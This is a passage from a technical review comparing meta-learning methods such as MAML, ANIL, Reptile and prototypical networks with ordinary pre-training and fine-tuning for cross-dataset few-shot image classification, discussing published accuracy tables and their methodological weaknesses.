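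Changing the settings also reverses the order of ANIL and MAML. ANIL beats MAML in all five rows with one large step but loses in all five with ten small steps. When a cross-dataset comparison reports a single step size per method, the methods' order could therefore depend on that choice.

The right half still gives reasonable evidence for changing the backbone. ANIL, which cannot change it, trails MAML there by 2.2 points on mini-ImageNet's own test, but by 4.7 points when networks trained on cars are tested on birds and by 6.6 points when they are tested on mini-ImageNet. BOIL also still leads MAML by about 3 points in the 1-shot versions of those two transfers. But ANIL trails by 6.6 points on Cars' own test too, so fine-grained classes seem to need new features even when the dataset stays the same.

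### Which layers to adapt

*BOIL* also tried updating different sets of layers in the inner loop on eight datasets, training and testing on each separately. In the four-layer network, the best set never included the head. It was the third convolutional layer alone on CUB, the third and fourth on FC-100, and the first three on VGG Flowers. But in a 12-layer network, the best set on aircraft images was the last block of layers and the head.

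In the four-layer network, the better choice of layers to update can differ between the bird and flower datasets. On 5-shot tasks from CUB, the bird dataset, updating only the third layer gave 80.52% accuracy and updating the first three gave 79.19%. On flowers, the same two choices gave 76.02% and 83.61%. The difference on birds is small and the paper does not report uncertainties for this experiment, so the evidence for a reversal is modest. The 7.6-point difference on flowers is much less likely to be noise. The flower images were 32 pixels wide and the bird images 84, so the subject matter may not be the only reason for the change.

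MAML changes its earlier layers more during adaptation when its tasks are more varied. Bohdal, Tian and colleagues (2023) built *Meta Omnium*, a benchmark that combines image recognition, marking object outlines and locating body joints. They compared MAML's layers before and after adaptation, much as Raghu and colleagues had done on mini-ImageNet. The head again changed most, but the earlier layers also changed considerably, by an amount that depended on the kind of task. They attribute the difference from the mini-ImageNet results to the wider range of tasks and image types. The feature reuse that Raghu and colleagues found therefore depends partly on the benchmark they used.

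Nakamura and Harada (2019), in *Revisiting Fine-Tuning for Few-Shot Learning*, directly measured how much updating the backbone helps on birds. They trained classifiers on mini-ImageNet classes without meta-learning, then used the support set to update either the final layer alone or the whole network. The table gives 5-shot accuracies at 224 by 224 pixels for a final layer that compares the directions of feature vectors.

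| Backbone | mini-ImageNet test classes: classifier only | Whole network | CUB: classifier only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 72.94 | 78.03 | 60.26 | 71.83 |
| ResNet-50 | 74.79 | 79.82 | 61.45 | 74.88 |
| ResNet-152 | 74.57 | 78.98 | 61.59 | 73.56 |
| VGG-16 | 77.48 | 78.80 | 65.56 | 71.92 |

Across all six backbones tested, updating the whole network beat updating only the classifier by 1.3 to 5.7 points on mini-ImageNet and by 6.4 to 13.4 points on birds. In several cases, training the classifier further did not help on the validation classes, so the classifier-only results there are for the initial classifier built from the support images.

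Updating the whole network helped less consistently with an ordinary final layer. On birds, the change in accuracy ranged from −1.4 to +4.8 points, depending on the backbone. The benefit also depended on having several support images per class. On 1-shot mini-ImageNet tasks, updating the whole network was no better than updating the classifier alone for any backbone. Nakamura and Harada suggest that several examples per class let fine-tuning reduce the variation within each class.

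Meta-RKHS-II fits this pattern to some extent, because its kernel formula approximately adapts the backbone as well as the head. That could explain why its lead is bigger on birds and flowers than on the source benchmarks. However, Zhou and colleagues did not test a version of the kernel restricted to the last layer, which would show how much the earlier layers contribute.

### Coarse and fine-grained targets

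Changing the dataset does not always make tasks harder. In *Revisiting Metric Learning for Few-Shot Image Classification*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2019) trained four methods on mini-ImageNet and tested them, without further training, on 20 random classes from each of four other datasets. Their K-tuplet network learns features that place an image closer to another image of its class than to several images of other classes. Relation networks learn the similarity measure as well as the features, and the CosFace method uses a loss from face recognition. Each cell gives the 1-shot accuracy, then the 5-shot accuracy.

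| Test classes from | Prototypical networks | Relation networks | CosFace | K-tuplet network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-ImageNet (own test) | 51.15 / 69.02 | 52.13 / 64.72 | not reported | 58.30 / 72.37 |
| Caltech-101 | 53.28 / 72.96 | 53.50 / 70.00 | 57.22 / 75.34 | 61.00 / 75.60 |
| CUB | 39.39 / 56.06 | 39.30 / 53.44 | 39.60 / 55.70 | 40.16 / 56.96 |
| Stanford Dogs | 33.11 / 45.94 | 31.59 / 41.95 | 43.16 / 49.32 | 37.33 / 49.97 |
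| Stanford Cars | 29.10 / 38.12 | 28.46 / 39.88 | 29.57 / 40.78 | 31.20 / 47.10 |

All three methods with a score on mini-ImageNet scored 1.4 to 5.3 points higher on Caltech-101 than on mini-ImageNet's own test classes. Li and colleagues attribute this to Caltech-101's images, which show single objects against plain backgrounds, whereas the bird, dog and car images have more complex backgrounds. Caltech-101's categories are also mostly broad, so both the classes and the images are easy to tell apart.

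Stanford Dogs contains photographs of 120 dog breeds from ImageNet, which is also the source of mini-ImageNet, but the three methods scored 18 to 23 points lower on it than on mini-ImageNet's own test. Their accuracy rose when they were tested on a different image collection with broad classes. In these tests, how narrow the classes were mattered more than the change of dataset, although the backgrounds may also have contributed.

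A target's difficulty raises or lowers the accuracy of all methods together, which changes the size of the gaps between them but cannot by itself reverse their order. A reversal requires a property of the target that affects the methods differently, and the table contains two plausible cases. On 1-shot dog tasks, CosFace beats the K-tuplet network by 5.8 points, but it trails by 0.6 to 3.8 points on the other three targets. On 5-shot tasks, prototypical networks beat relation networks by 2.6 to 4.0 points on Caltech-101, birds and dogs, but trail by 1.8 points on cars. The intervals are all below one point, but they reflect only which test tasks were drawn, and each target contributed just 20 classes.

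Li and colleagues do not explain either reversal. The first disappears with five support images, where the K-tuplet network leads on dogs by 0.7 points, so the dog breeds alone do not cause it.

### Resolution

Image size can also change the gap between two methods. Nakamura and Harada trained and tested their backbones on mini-ImageNet at 224 by 224 and 84 by 84 pixels, and the ranking changed. With the whole network updated on 5-shot tasks, ResNet-50 scored 79.82% and VGG-16 scored 78.80% at the higher resolution, but at the lower one ResNet-50 scored 70.80% and VGG-16 scored 74.50%. ResNet-152 dropped 11.0 points, compared with 4.3 for VGG-16. Nakamura and Harada suggest reconsidering low-resolution mini-ImageNet as a test of few-shot learning, because it partly measures how well a backbone handles small images.

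This reversal occurs between backbones that use the same adaptation rule, so it does not show that resolution reverses the order of MAML and Reptile, which share a four-layer network. It is more of a concern when a paper compares a new method on one backbone with older results on another. In the FC-100 experiment, where the training images were 32×32 pixels and the target images were 84×84, resolution could still favor a method whose adaptation corrects low-level features over one that leaves them unchanged.

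### A test for the Reptile and MAML reversal

After training on FC-100, Reptile beats MAML on 1-shot birds but loses to it on 1-shot flowers, which the accuracy scale cannot explain. If the reversal is real, it comes either from the features the two methods learned on FC-100 or from how their inner loops use the support set. Unlike ANIL and BOIL, which update different layers, Reptile and MAML both update every layer, but their step sizes, optimisers and numbers of steps differ.

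Raghu and colleagues' freezing experiment would help separate the two explanations. This would mean skipping the inner loop in both trained networks and classifying bird and flower queries by comparing their features with those of the support images. If the reversal remained, it would have to come from the learned features. If it disappeared, the inner loops would be responsible, and varying the step size on each target would show whether one of them was under-adapting or overshooting. Zhou and colleagues report neither measurement.

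## How the training dataset and the target fit together

A few-shot method can reuse or adapt only what its backbone learned from its training images. In the FC-100 experiment, all seven methods did better on birds after training on mini-ImageNet than after training on FC-100. With only two source benchmarks, it is hard to tell which property of a source matters. *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego, 2026) compares more sources, using each of eight datasets as a source for the other seven.

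Standard benchmarks may overstate few-shot accuracy. Their training and test classes come from one dataset, so the network has already been trained on thousands of labelled pictures of the same general kind as the test images. Someone with five scans of a rare disease usually has no large labelled collection of similar scans.

### Eight datasets, each as source and target

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Original width in pixels |
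|---|---|---|---|
| Capitan | music notation | 28 | 64 |
| Egyptian | hieroglyphs | 18 | 64 |
| Greek | handwritten characters | 112 | 64 |
| TKH | characters from historical documents | 347 | 64 |
| Omniglot | handwritten characters | 1,623 | 105 |
| OrganAMNIST | medical images | 11 | 64 |
| CIFAR-FS | natural images | 100 | 32 |
| mini-ImageNet | natural images | 100 | 84 |

Galan-Cuenca and colleagues resized every image to 40 by 40 pixels. This stops differences in resolution from affecting the comparison, but it discards more than three quarters of the pixels in a mini-ImageNet image.

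They tested three methods that classify by comparing features: Matching Networks, prototypical networks and relation networks. The tasks had 5 or 20 classes and 1, 5 or 10 support images per class. They meta-trained each network on 4,000 tasks from its source, a step the paper calls pre-training, and then tested it on 4,000 tasks. They repeated everything five times with different random seeds and class splits.

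The baseline network had no source training and learned only from the support set. A source's "gain" is how many percentage points training on it adds over that baseline.

For the five datasets without a public few-shot split, about 80% of the classes went to training. OrganAMNIST has 11 classes, so the same split would leave two for testing, too few for a 5-way task. That dataset must have been split differently.

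### What other classes of the same dataset are worth

Training on other classes of the target's own dataset gained 33.41 points on average, compared with 23.75 points for training on a different dataset, averaged over all seven possible sources. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues call this 9.66-point difference the optimistic bias of standard benchmarks.

| Target | Gain, same-dataset source | Gain, different source | Difference |
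|---|---|---|---|
| mini-ImageNet | 9.97 | 7.95 | 2.02 |
| CIFAR-FS | 13.43 | 10.45 | 2.98 |
| Average of all eight targets | 33.41 | 23.75 | 9.66 |

The bias is small for natural images and much larger for the other six targets, where the difference is about 12 points if the averages weight all eight targets equally. On music notation and the four sets of written characters, training on the same dataset gained 37 to 46 points.

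The small difference for natural images is surprising because six of the seven other sources for mini-ImageNet contain no natural images. The difference may be small partly because no source helped much on mini-ImageNet. Even its own training classes added only 10 points, so there was little gain to lose by training on a different source.

The average gain of 23.75 points is probably too high, because the paper also reports average gains of 23.64 points in 5-way tasks and 10 points in 20-way tasks, and a combined average cannot exceed both. An appendix gives 20.35 points for what appears to be the same quantity. This figure is consistent with the breakdown and would raise the optimistic bias from 9.66 to about 13 points.

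The networks were also weak. On 20-way 5-shot Omniglot tasks, training on Omniglot's own classes gave 61.7%, whereas MAML reached 96.4% on tasks of this kind in experiments by Raghu and colleagues. The networks may have had too few practice tasks, since they trained on 4,000 and Finn and colleagues trained MAML for 60,000 rounds. Training on the other sources gave between 45.5% and 72.6% on the same test, so the best of them beat Omniglot's own classes by almost 11 points. A better-trained network might benefit more from its own dataset, so these gains are a poor guide to the size of the bias in published benchmark scores.

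In 20-way tasks on both natural-image targets, a network trained on 4,000 tasks from a different dataset was less accurate than one trained from scratch on the support set. The comparison somewhat favors the network trained from scratch, because it trains on the target's labelled images while the transferred network only compares them with the query, but it is still a clear case of training on the wrong dataset lowering accuracy.

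The average gain falls from 23.64 points in 5-way tests to 10 points in 20-way tests, but this overstates the effect of having more classes because the two averages cover different datasets. Under the stated splits, only Greek, TKH, Omniglot, CIFAR-FS and mini-ImageNet have the 20 test classes that a 20-way test needs. The two natural-image datasets therefore make up two fifths of the datasets in the 20-way average but only a quarter of those in the 5-way average.

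The gap between methods also depended on the source dataset. Of the three methods, prototypical networks gained the most from different datasets, more than 30 points on several targets. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues suggest that class averages transfer more robustly than a learned similarity function, which may need evidence from the target. But each gain is relative to that method's own baseline, so a method that learns badly from the support set alone would show a large gain even if its final accuracy were ordinary.

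### Adapting to the support set after training

They then continued training the network on small practice tasks drawn from the target's support set, in three rounds of 1,000 tasks at a tenth of the initial learning rate. This raised accuracy by an average of 7.69 points after initial training on a different dataset, but by only 1.37 points after initial training on the same dataset.

The benefit grew with the number of support images per class. After training on a different dataset, it was 3.80 points with one image, 9.12 with five and 10.15 with ten. After training on the same dataset, it was −0.45 points with one image and 3.19 with ten. The largest benefit was 16.97 points, on OrganAMNIST with ten images.

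The way the step builds its practice tasks helps explain the weak 1-shot results. It draws both the support and query images of a practice task from the target's support set, with replacement. If a class has only one image, that image serves as both, so the network is trained to match an image to itself. This can push different classes apart in feature space, but the network cannot learn what two photographs of the same class have in common.

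Adaptation therefore reduces the difference between source datasets. The difference would shrink from 9.66 points to about 3.3, or from about 13 to about 7 if the appendix figure is right.

The source's labels mattered little, and what its images look like seems to matter more. In one label-free variant, each image becomes its own class, with slightly altered copies as the support set and the original as the query. With adaptation, this variant gained 27.71 points from different datasets, compared with 27.97 for training with the real labels. Another variant, which sorts the images into clusters and treats each cluster as a class, gained 24.98 points.

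### Three parts of the error on a target

Galan-Cuenca and colleagues explain these results by splitting the error on the target into three parts. The risk R(θ) of a network with weights θ is its average loss on the query images of many tasks. They write

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{tgt}}(\theta)\;\lesssim\;\mathcal{R}_{\text{src}}(\theta)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{disc}(\text{src},\text{tgt})+\lambda_{\text{src,tgt}}.$$

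The source risk is the error on new tasks from the source dataset. It is low when training goes well, but it contains no information about the target.

The discrepancy, disc, measures how differently the backbone's feature vectors are distributed on the source and target datasets. It should be small when the source and target are different classes from one dataset, and larger when the source is handwriting and the target is medical images.

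The residual, λ, is the error of the best single predictor for both datasets using these features. In the earlier invented example, where the backbone records only a bird's shape, the source risk and the discrepancy could both be small even though accuracy is no better than chance, because the missing wing marking increases only λ. Adapting to the support set can reduce λ, but measuring λ requires labelled target images.

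The relation imitates a proved result. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a classifier h that sorts inputs into two categories and is applied unchanged to a source S and a target T. Its error rates $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ satisfy

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le \varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d(S,T)+\lambda .$$

Here ½d is the largest difference, over all pairs of allowed classifiers, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. Let h* be the allowed classifier with the lowest combined error on source and target, and let λ be that error. The proof has three steps.

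1. On the target, h is wrong at most as often as h* is wrong plus how often h and h* disagree.
2. By the definition of d, they disagree on the target at most ½d more often than on the source.
3. On the source, they disagree at most as often as h is wrong plus how often h* is wrong.

The bound is the sum of these terms. For example, if h is wrong on 10% of source inputs, ½d is 15%, and h* is wrong on 2% of source inputs and 3% of target inputs, then h is wrong on at most 30% of target inputs.

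For few-shot tasks, the relation is only an analogy with this theorem, because the proof needs one classifier that labels both datasets and a few-shot method builds a new classifier for every task. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues acknowledge that the classical bounds do not directly cover tasks with separate classes, and they call their formula "adaptation-inspired". They measure accuracies but not the three terms, so their experiments do not test the formula.

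Even where the theorem holds, it may be uninformative. If the allowed classifiers can tell source images from target images perfectly, ½d can reach 1, and the upper bound on the error is then 100% or more. A classifier could probably separate FC-100 images from CUB photographs easily by their sharpness alone. A high bound also does not imply a high error. On Omniglot, training on the best other dataset gave better results than training on Omniglot's own classes, although the discrepancy was presumably larger.

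*Transfer Meta-Learning* (Jose, Simeone and Durisi, 2020) bounds the difference between the loss measured in meta-training and the average loss on new tasks from a different task distribution. The bound on the average difference contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence between source and target data, which compares how probable each kind of data is under the two distributions. This bound suits cases such as a health application trained on one population and used on another, where the same conditions occur at different rates. The divergence is infinite when the source and target have no data in common, so the bound would probably guarantee nothing for a network trained on FC-100 and tested on birds.

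### Choosing a source in advance

Similarity to the target helps in choosing a source dataset, but it is not enough on its own. *Understanding Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning Based on Domain Similarity and Few-Shot Difficulty* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2022) measures similarity by how far the average feature vectors of the source classes would have to move to match those of the target classes. It also measures how hard the target is in itself, by training a network on a labelled fifth of the target data and recording its 5-way 5-shot accuracy on the rest.

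One study compared ordinary training on ImageNet's labelled photographs with label-free training on a fifth of the target's own images. Crop diseases and chest X-rays were both among the targets least similar to ImageNet, but crop diseases were the easiest of the eight targets and chest X-rays the hardest. On 1-shot crop-disease tasks, a label-free method called SimCLR raised accuracy from 74.18% to 90.94%. On chest X-rays it lowered accuracy from 22.48% to 21.41%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. CUB, a set of bird photographs, was the second most similar to ImageNet but also the third hardest, so a similar training dataset does not make bird tasks easy.

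Galan-Cuenca and colleagues tried to predict the best source before any training on it. They described each source–target pair by numbers of four kinds:

- differences in general properties, such as brightness, number of classes and broad type of content
- the overlap between the two datasets' feature vectors
- how tightly the source's classes cluster for a small network trained on the target's support set
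- how well a network trained to reconstruct the support images can reconstruct the source's images

No single measurement predicted the gain well. The best was the average number of images per class, which had a correlation of 0.365 with the gain. Factor analysis, which combines measurements that tend to vary together into a few "factors", produced seven factors. One of them had a correlation of 0.748 with the gain, and this became the score. Picking the source with the highest score for each target gave a median gain 1.37 points below that of the best source.

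The score was calibrated on the same pairs it was tested on. It uses the one factor out of seven that correlated most strongly with the measured gains, and its sign was set the same way. The paper describes no targets held out from this step. The shortfall of 1.37 points therefore shows how well the score fits these eight datasets, and the shortfall could be larger on a new target.

The correlation is too strong to come only from picking the best of seven factors, since with 56 source–target pairs the best of seven meaningless factors would typically reach only about 0.2. But the gains range from about 8 points on mini-ImageNet to far more on written characters, so a factor that only distinguished these targets would correlate well with the gain without helping anyone choose a source. The shortfall is the better test because it compares sources for the same target. Whether the factor helps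 choose a source for a new target still needs to be tested, by calibrating on seven targets, choosing a source for the eighth, and repeating this for each target.

A much simpler rule, choosing a source with the same broad type of content as the target, did nearly as well. Its median shortfall was 2.41 points, and it requires no fitting. It cannot rank the sources for music notation, hieroglyphs or medical images, because no other dataset here has the same type of content. It also cannot choose between FC-100 and mini-ImageNet for birds, since both contain natural images.

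Choosing the source dataset with the score beat the average source by 6.8 to 8.7 points without adaptation and by 3.0 to 3.5 points with it. The paper also reports a lead of 23.0 to 33.6 points over the worst source with adaptation. Elsewhere, however, even the best source beats the worst by only 11.2 points on average, so the two comparisons must use different averages. The lead over the average source is the safer measure of how much the score helps.

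### From FC-100 to mini-ImageNet

In *Acquiring and Adapting Priors for Novel Tasks via Neural Meta-Architectures*, Babu (2025) trained networks on FC-100 and tested them on mini-ImageNet. The experiment compared standard residual networks (ResNets, deep networks with shortcut connections between layers) with versions built from hypernetworks, which are networks that generate the weights of other networks. In Babu's design, each layer has its own embedding, a set of numbers that a small hypernetwork turns into that layer's weights.

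Both kinds of network were first trained as ordinary classifiers and then with MAML, because training a deep network from scratch with MAML often gives accuracy near chance. In the hypernetwork version, the inner loop changes only the embeddings and the final layer, while the outer loop also trains the hypernetwork. The table gives accuracies on 5-way tasks from mini-ImageNet's test classes.

| Source | Network | 1-shot, standard | 1-shot, hypernetwork | 5-shot, standard | 5-shot, hypernetwork |
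|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-ImageNet | ResNet, 12 layers | 57.65 | 58.00 | 74.33 | 73.00 |
| FC-100 | wide ResNet, 16 layers | 40.75 | 43.17 | 53.20 | 58.66 |
| FC-100 | wide ResNet, 28 layers | 39.65 | 43.56 | 49.80 | 58.30 |

When training and test classes came from the same dataset, the standard network and the hypernetwork version were within 1.4 points of each other, and the standard network was ahead on 5-shot tasks. After training on FC-100, the hypernetwork version led by 2.4 to 3.9 points on 1-shot tasks and by 5.5 to 8.5 points on 5-shot tasks. Babu concludes that hypernetworks adapt better when the test distribution differs from the training distribution.

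However, the networks being compared differ in architecture as well as training dataset. Those trained on mini-ImageNet were 12-layer ResNets, while those trained on FC-100 were wide ResNets with 16 or 28 layers. The 5-shot lead was 5.5 points for one FC-100 network and 8.5 for the other, so the type of network affects the gap. Without the same network trained on both datasets, it is impossible to tell how much of the wider lead comes from the change of dataset. The thesis gives no uncertainties for these accuracies.

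Moving from FC-100 to mini-ImageNet is also a smaller shift than moving to bird images, because FC-100's training classes include buses and bowls, and mini-ImageNet's test classes include school buses and mixing bowls.

Babu explains the lead by how far the weights move during adaptation. The weights that the hypernetwork generates moved much further in the inner loop than those of the standard network. But the design itself makes this likely. The hypernetwork is linear, so a layer's weights are w = Ge, where e is the embedding and G the hypernetwork's matrix. A gradient step of size α on the embedding changes the weights to

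$$w' = w-\alpha\,GG^{\top}\nabla_w\mathcal{L}.$$

The outer loop therefore learned a matrix, $GG^{\top}$, that rescales the step in every direction. If G multiplied the embedding by 3, the weights would take steps nine times as large. Both designs used an inner step size of 0.01, which may have been too small for the standard networks to adapt fully on mini-ImageNet. First-order MAML seems to have under-adapted on birds with the same step size in *Meta-Dataset*. Babu does not report testing the standard networks with a larger step.

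The result is also older than the thesis. An undated paper by Babu, Savarese and Maire, *HyperNetwork Designs for Improved Classification and Robust Meta-Learning*, reports the same accuracies and cites nothing newer than 2019. The standard networks are therefore probably baselines from around 2020, before the BOIL paper showed how much inner-loop settings can change a cross-dataset comparison.

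## Meta-learning compared with ordinary pre-training and fine-tuning

All seven methods in the FC-100 experiment were trained on small tasks before the bird and flower tests. A simpler approach instead trains the backbone as an ordinary classifier on all the source classes at once (pre-training), then uses each target task's support set to train a new final layer or the whole network (fine-tuning). Zhou and colleagues did not include this baseline, but two groups that did so in 2019 found that it beat the common meta-learners on unfamiliar datasets. In later work, the best-performing approach often changed with the training, the backbone and the amount of adaptation.

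### A plain classifier on bird photographs

In *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Classification*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) retrained four meta-learners and two baselines with the same optimiser and data augmentation. The plain baseline pre-trains the backbone, freezes it, and trains a new linear classifier on the support set for 100 steps. Baseline++ uses a classifier that compares feature vectors by direction, which pulls images of the same class closer together. The table gives 5-way 5-shot accuracies for ResNet-18 on 224-pixel images, with uncertainties of 0.5 to 0.8 points.

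| Method | CUB → CUB | mini-ImageNet → mini-ImageNet | mini-ImageNet → CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 82.85 | 74.27 | 65.57 |
| Baseline++ | 83.58 | 75.68 | 62.04 |
| Matching Networks | 84.45 | 68.88 | 53.07 |
| Prototypical networks | 86.64 | 73.68 | 62.02 |
| Relation networks | 84.05 | 69.83 | 57.71 |
| First-order MAML | 83.47 | 65.72 | 51.34 |

When both training and test classes were birds, all four meta-learners scored above the plain baseline, by 0.6 to 3.8 points. After training on mini-ImageNet, all four scored below it when tested on birds, by 3.6 to 14.2 points. The meta-learners even had some help from the target dataset in this cross-dataset test, because Chen and colleagues chose each one's training snapshot by its accuracy on validation classes from CUB.

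"A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification" tested whether the meta-learners adapted too little. It gave first-order MAML 100 gradient steps, as many as the baseline, and trained a new classifier on the features of Matching Networks. Both changes raised accuracy considerably, most of all on birds after mini-ImageNet training. The same extra training could lower the accuracy of prototypical networks when the test classes were similar to the training classes.

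Earlier papers had also underestimated the baseline's accuracy. The published figure for a four-layer network on 5-shot mini-ImageNet tasks was 51.04%, but the baseline scored 54.50% when trained without random crops, flips and colour changes, and 62.53% when trained with them.

Backbone depth also affects the comparison. When six methods were trained and tested on CUB, the gap between the best and worst 5-shot results was 15.2 points with a four-layer backbone and 4.7 points with a 34-layer one. The plain baseline came last with four layers, 11 points behind the next-worst method, but ranked in the middle with 34. Chen and colleagues ran the cross-dataset test only with ResNet-18, so it is unclear how well a plain baseline would have done against the four-layer networks of Zhou and colleagues.

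The baselines did not always do better when the test dataset differed from the training dataset. After training on Omniglot's handwritten characters and testing on EMNIST, which contains English letters and digits, the meta-learners scored 70.4% to 75.6% on 1-shot tasks, while the baselines scored 63.9% and 64.7%. With five images per class, all six methods were within 3 points of each other. The networks had four layers and were trained without data augmentation because characters are sensitive to rotation. Chen and colleagues think the lack of augmentation caused the baselines to overfit the training classes.

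### Crops, satellite images, skin and chest X-rays

The bird dataset and mini-ImageNet both contain ordinary photographs. *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (Guo, Codella and colleagues, 2019) uses four target datasets that are progressively less like them. Photographs of diseased crops are the closest. Satellite images lack perspective, close-ups of skin lesions lack perspective and natural scenes, and chest X-rays lack perspective, natural scenes and colour. The study trained a ResNet-10 on mini-ImageNet and tested every method on the same 600 tasks, which removes some of the noise from the comparisons. The 5-way 5-shot accuracies are below.

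| Method | Crop diseases | Satellite | Skin lesions | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained backbone, new classifier | 69.68 | 58.00 | 37.91 | 21.80 |
| MAML | 78.05 | 71.70 | 40.13 | 23.48 |
| Prototypical networks | 79.72 | 73.29 | 39.57 | 24.05 |
| SVM head (MetaOptNet) | 68.41 | 64.44 | 36.28 | 22.53 |
| Pre-trained backbone, new classifier | 87.48 | 75.69 | 43.56 | 25.35 |
| Pre-trained backbone, whole network fine-tuned | 89.25 | 79.08 | 48.11 | 25.97 |

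A frozen pre-trained backbone beat every meta-learner on all four targets, so ordinary training seems to have produced features that transfer better. Fine-tuning the whole network added another 0.6 to 4.6 points. The first layer changed most on every target, whereas Raghu and colleagues had found that MAML's early layers hardly change on mini-ImageNet.

Additional support images helped fine-tuning more than meta-learning. On skin lesions, prototypical networks trailed the fine-tuned network by 8.5 points with five images per class and by 14.5 with 50. The number of images also changed the ranking of the meta-learners. Lee, Maji and colleagues found that the SVM head beat class averages by 3 points on FC-100. Here, with five images per class, it trailed them by 11 points on crops and 9 on satellite images, but with 50 it matched or beat them on all four targets.

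Guo and colleagues report that meta-learning trailed fine-tuning by 12.8 points on average. The best meta-learner, prototypical networks, trailed by 7.45 points, averaging 59.78% over all targets and support sizes against 67.23% for whole-network fine-tuning. MAML ran out of memory with 50 images per class, and its published average appears to count those four missing results as zero. On the eight settings that MAML completed, it and prototypical networks both average 58.1%, 6.4 points behind fine-tuning.

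In the same study, Matching Networks also did worse on average than an untrained network. That result is suspect, because their accuracy on satellite images fell from 77.10% with 20 images per class to 54.44% with 50. More labelled images should not lower accuracy by 23 points, so the method may have failed for a technical reason with 50 images per class.

One of the tested methods, the feature-wise transform, was designed to help models handle a change of dataset. It randomly rescales and shifts features during meta-training to imitate other kinds of images. It lowered average accuracy for all three meta-learners that used it, by 3.1 points for prototypical networks.

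### Benchmarks with many targets

*Meta-Dataset*, which showed how strongly MAML's accuracy depends on its step size, also compared meta-learners with fine-tuning on ten datasets. Its tasks vary more than 5-way 5-shot tasks. Most have 5 to 50 classes, and the support images, up to 500 per task, are divided unequally among the classes. The networks in the next table were trained only on ImageNet. Proto-MAML, which Lee and colleagues also tested, combines class averages with gradient steps.

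| Target | Fine-tuning | Prototypical networks | Proto-MAML (first-order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 57.31 | 68.79 | 68.66 |
| VGG Flowers | 85.51 | 85.27 | 87.15 |
| Drawings | 42.60 | 48.96 | 51.52 |
| Aircraft | 68.69 | 53.10 | 55.95 |
| Traffic signs | 66.79 | 47.12 | 48.83 |

Proto-MAML had the best average rank over the ten datasets (1.85), followed by prototypical networks (2.65) and fine-tuning (2.9). But fine-tuning beat Proto-MAML by 18 points on traffic signs and lost to it by 11 on birds. Chen and colleagues found the opposite on birds. One likely reason is that *Meta-Dataset* keeps ImageNet's carnivores for validation and its devices for testing, which leaves ImageNet's many bird classes in the training set, so these networks had already trained on birds. The meta-learners could also start from pre-trained weights.

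A further experiment isolated the effect of meta-training by comparing meta-trained Matching Networks, prototypical networks and Proto-MAML with versions that applied the same classification rules to features from ordinary pre-training. Meta-training usually helped slightly when ImageNet was the only source dataset, but with eight source datasets it often gave no benefit and sometimes hurt performance.

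*A Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark to Compare Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches* (Dumoulin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) combines this benchmark with VTAB, a set of tasks from research on pre-trained networks. It keeps 18 VTAB tasks, each with 1,000 labelled images. Some use natural photographs, some use specialised images such as satellite or medical pictures, and some are "structured" tasks, such as counting objects or judging distances. The paper mainly compares Big Transfer (BiT), which is ordinary pre-training followed by fine-tuning, with CrossTransformers (CTX), a meta-learner that builds each class's prototype to match the regions of the query image.

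*Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark* (2021), another version of the same study, reports these average accuracies after training on ImageNet alone.

| Method | Backbone | Meta-Dataset tasks | VTAB tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 101 layers, widened | 75.06 | 68.04 |
| BiT | 18 layers | 71.48 | 64.32 |
| CTX | 34 layers | 71.60 | 50.46 |
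| Proto-MAML | 18 layers | 57.06 | 46.33 |
| Prototypical networks | 18 layers | 53.80 | 42.01 |

The 18-layer BiT and the 34-layer CTX tie on Meta-Dataset, but BiT leads by 14 points on VTAB. The VTAB tasks suit fine-tuning in two ways. Each provides 1,000 labelled images, which helps a method that can change its model a great deal. Dumoulin and colleagues also chose BiT's step size and number of steps for VTAB using validation images from the same tasks, while the meta-learners used settings chosen on Meta-Dataset tasks.

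Meta-learners are hard to scale because each training step has to hold an entire support set in memory. *Memory Efficient Meta-Learning with Large Images* (2021) introduced LITE, a training method that eases this limit. With larger images, the meta-learner Simple CNAPs improved from 68.4% to 73.9% on the Meta-Dataset tasks, ahead of the 18-layer BiT at 71.5%. On VTAB it reached 51.4%, against BiT's 64.3%. It trailed BiT by 3.3 points on natural photographs but by 22 on the structured tasks, so larger images helped much less on tasks unlike any in training.

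### Two ways to fine-tune

Fine-tuning also covers a range of methods. The VTAB study included MD-Transfer, the fine-tuning baseline from *Meta-Dataset*, and a version of BiT with the same 18-layer architecture, image size and ImageNet training data. MD-Transfer beat BiT on traffic signs, 85.31% to 69.53%, but lost on birds, 61.23% to 81.65%. This reversal, by 16 points one way and 20 the other, is larger than most reversals between meta-learning and fine-tuning. The two methods differ in optimiser, step size, number of steps, normalisation and type of final layer.

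Proto-MAML's settings mattered as well. The search that chose them allowed at most ten inner-loop steps in training and picked ten, with a step size of 0.0054. Accuracy improved on both sets of tasks when the inner loop instead ran for 100 steps of size 0.01, as in MD-Transfer. Dumoulin and colleagues conclude that restricting how far a network can adapt lowers accuracy more than the refined starting weights raise it.

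### More pre-training data

The largest BiT networks were trained on up to 300 million images from JFT, an internal Google dataset. The next table compares them with CTX, which was trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images.

| Target | BiT, ImageNet (1.3 million) | BiT, ImageNet-21k (13 million) | BiT, JFT (300 million) | CTX, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.02 | 98.10 | 97.06 | 72.92 |
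| Common objects (MSCOCO) | 69.74 | 76.07 | 76.36 | 51.39 |
| Drawings | 65.08 | 69.16 | 71.27 | 73.29 |
| Omniglot characters | 72.35 | 78.49 | 76.45 | 84.55 |
| Traffic signs | 76.23 | 72.51 | 69.13 | 80.12 |

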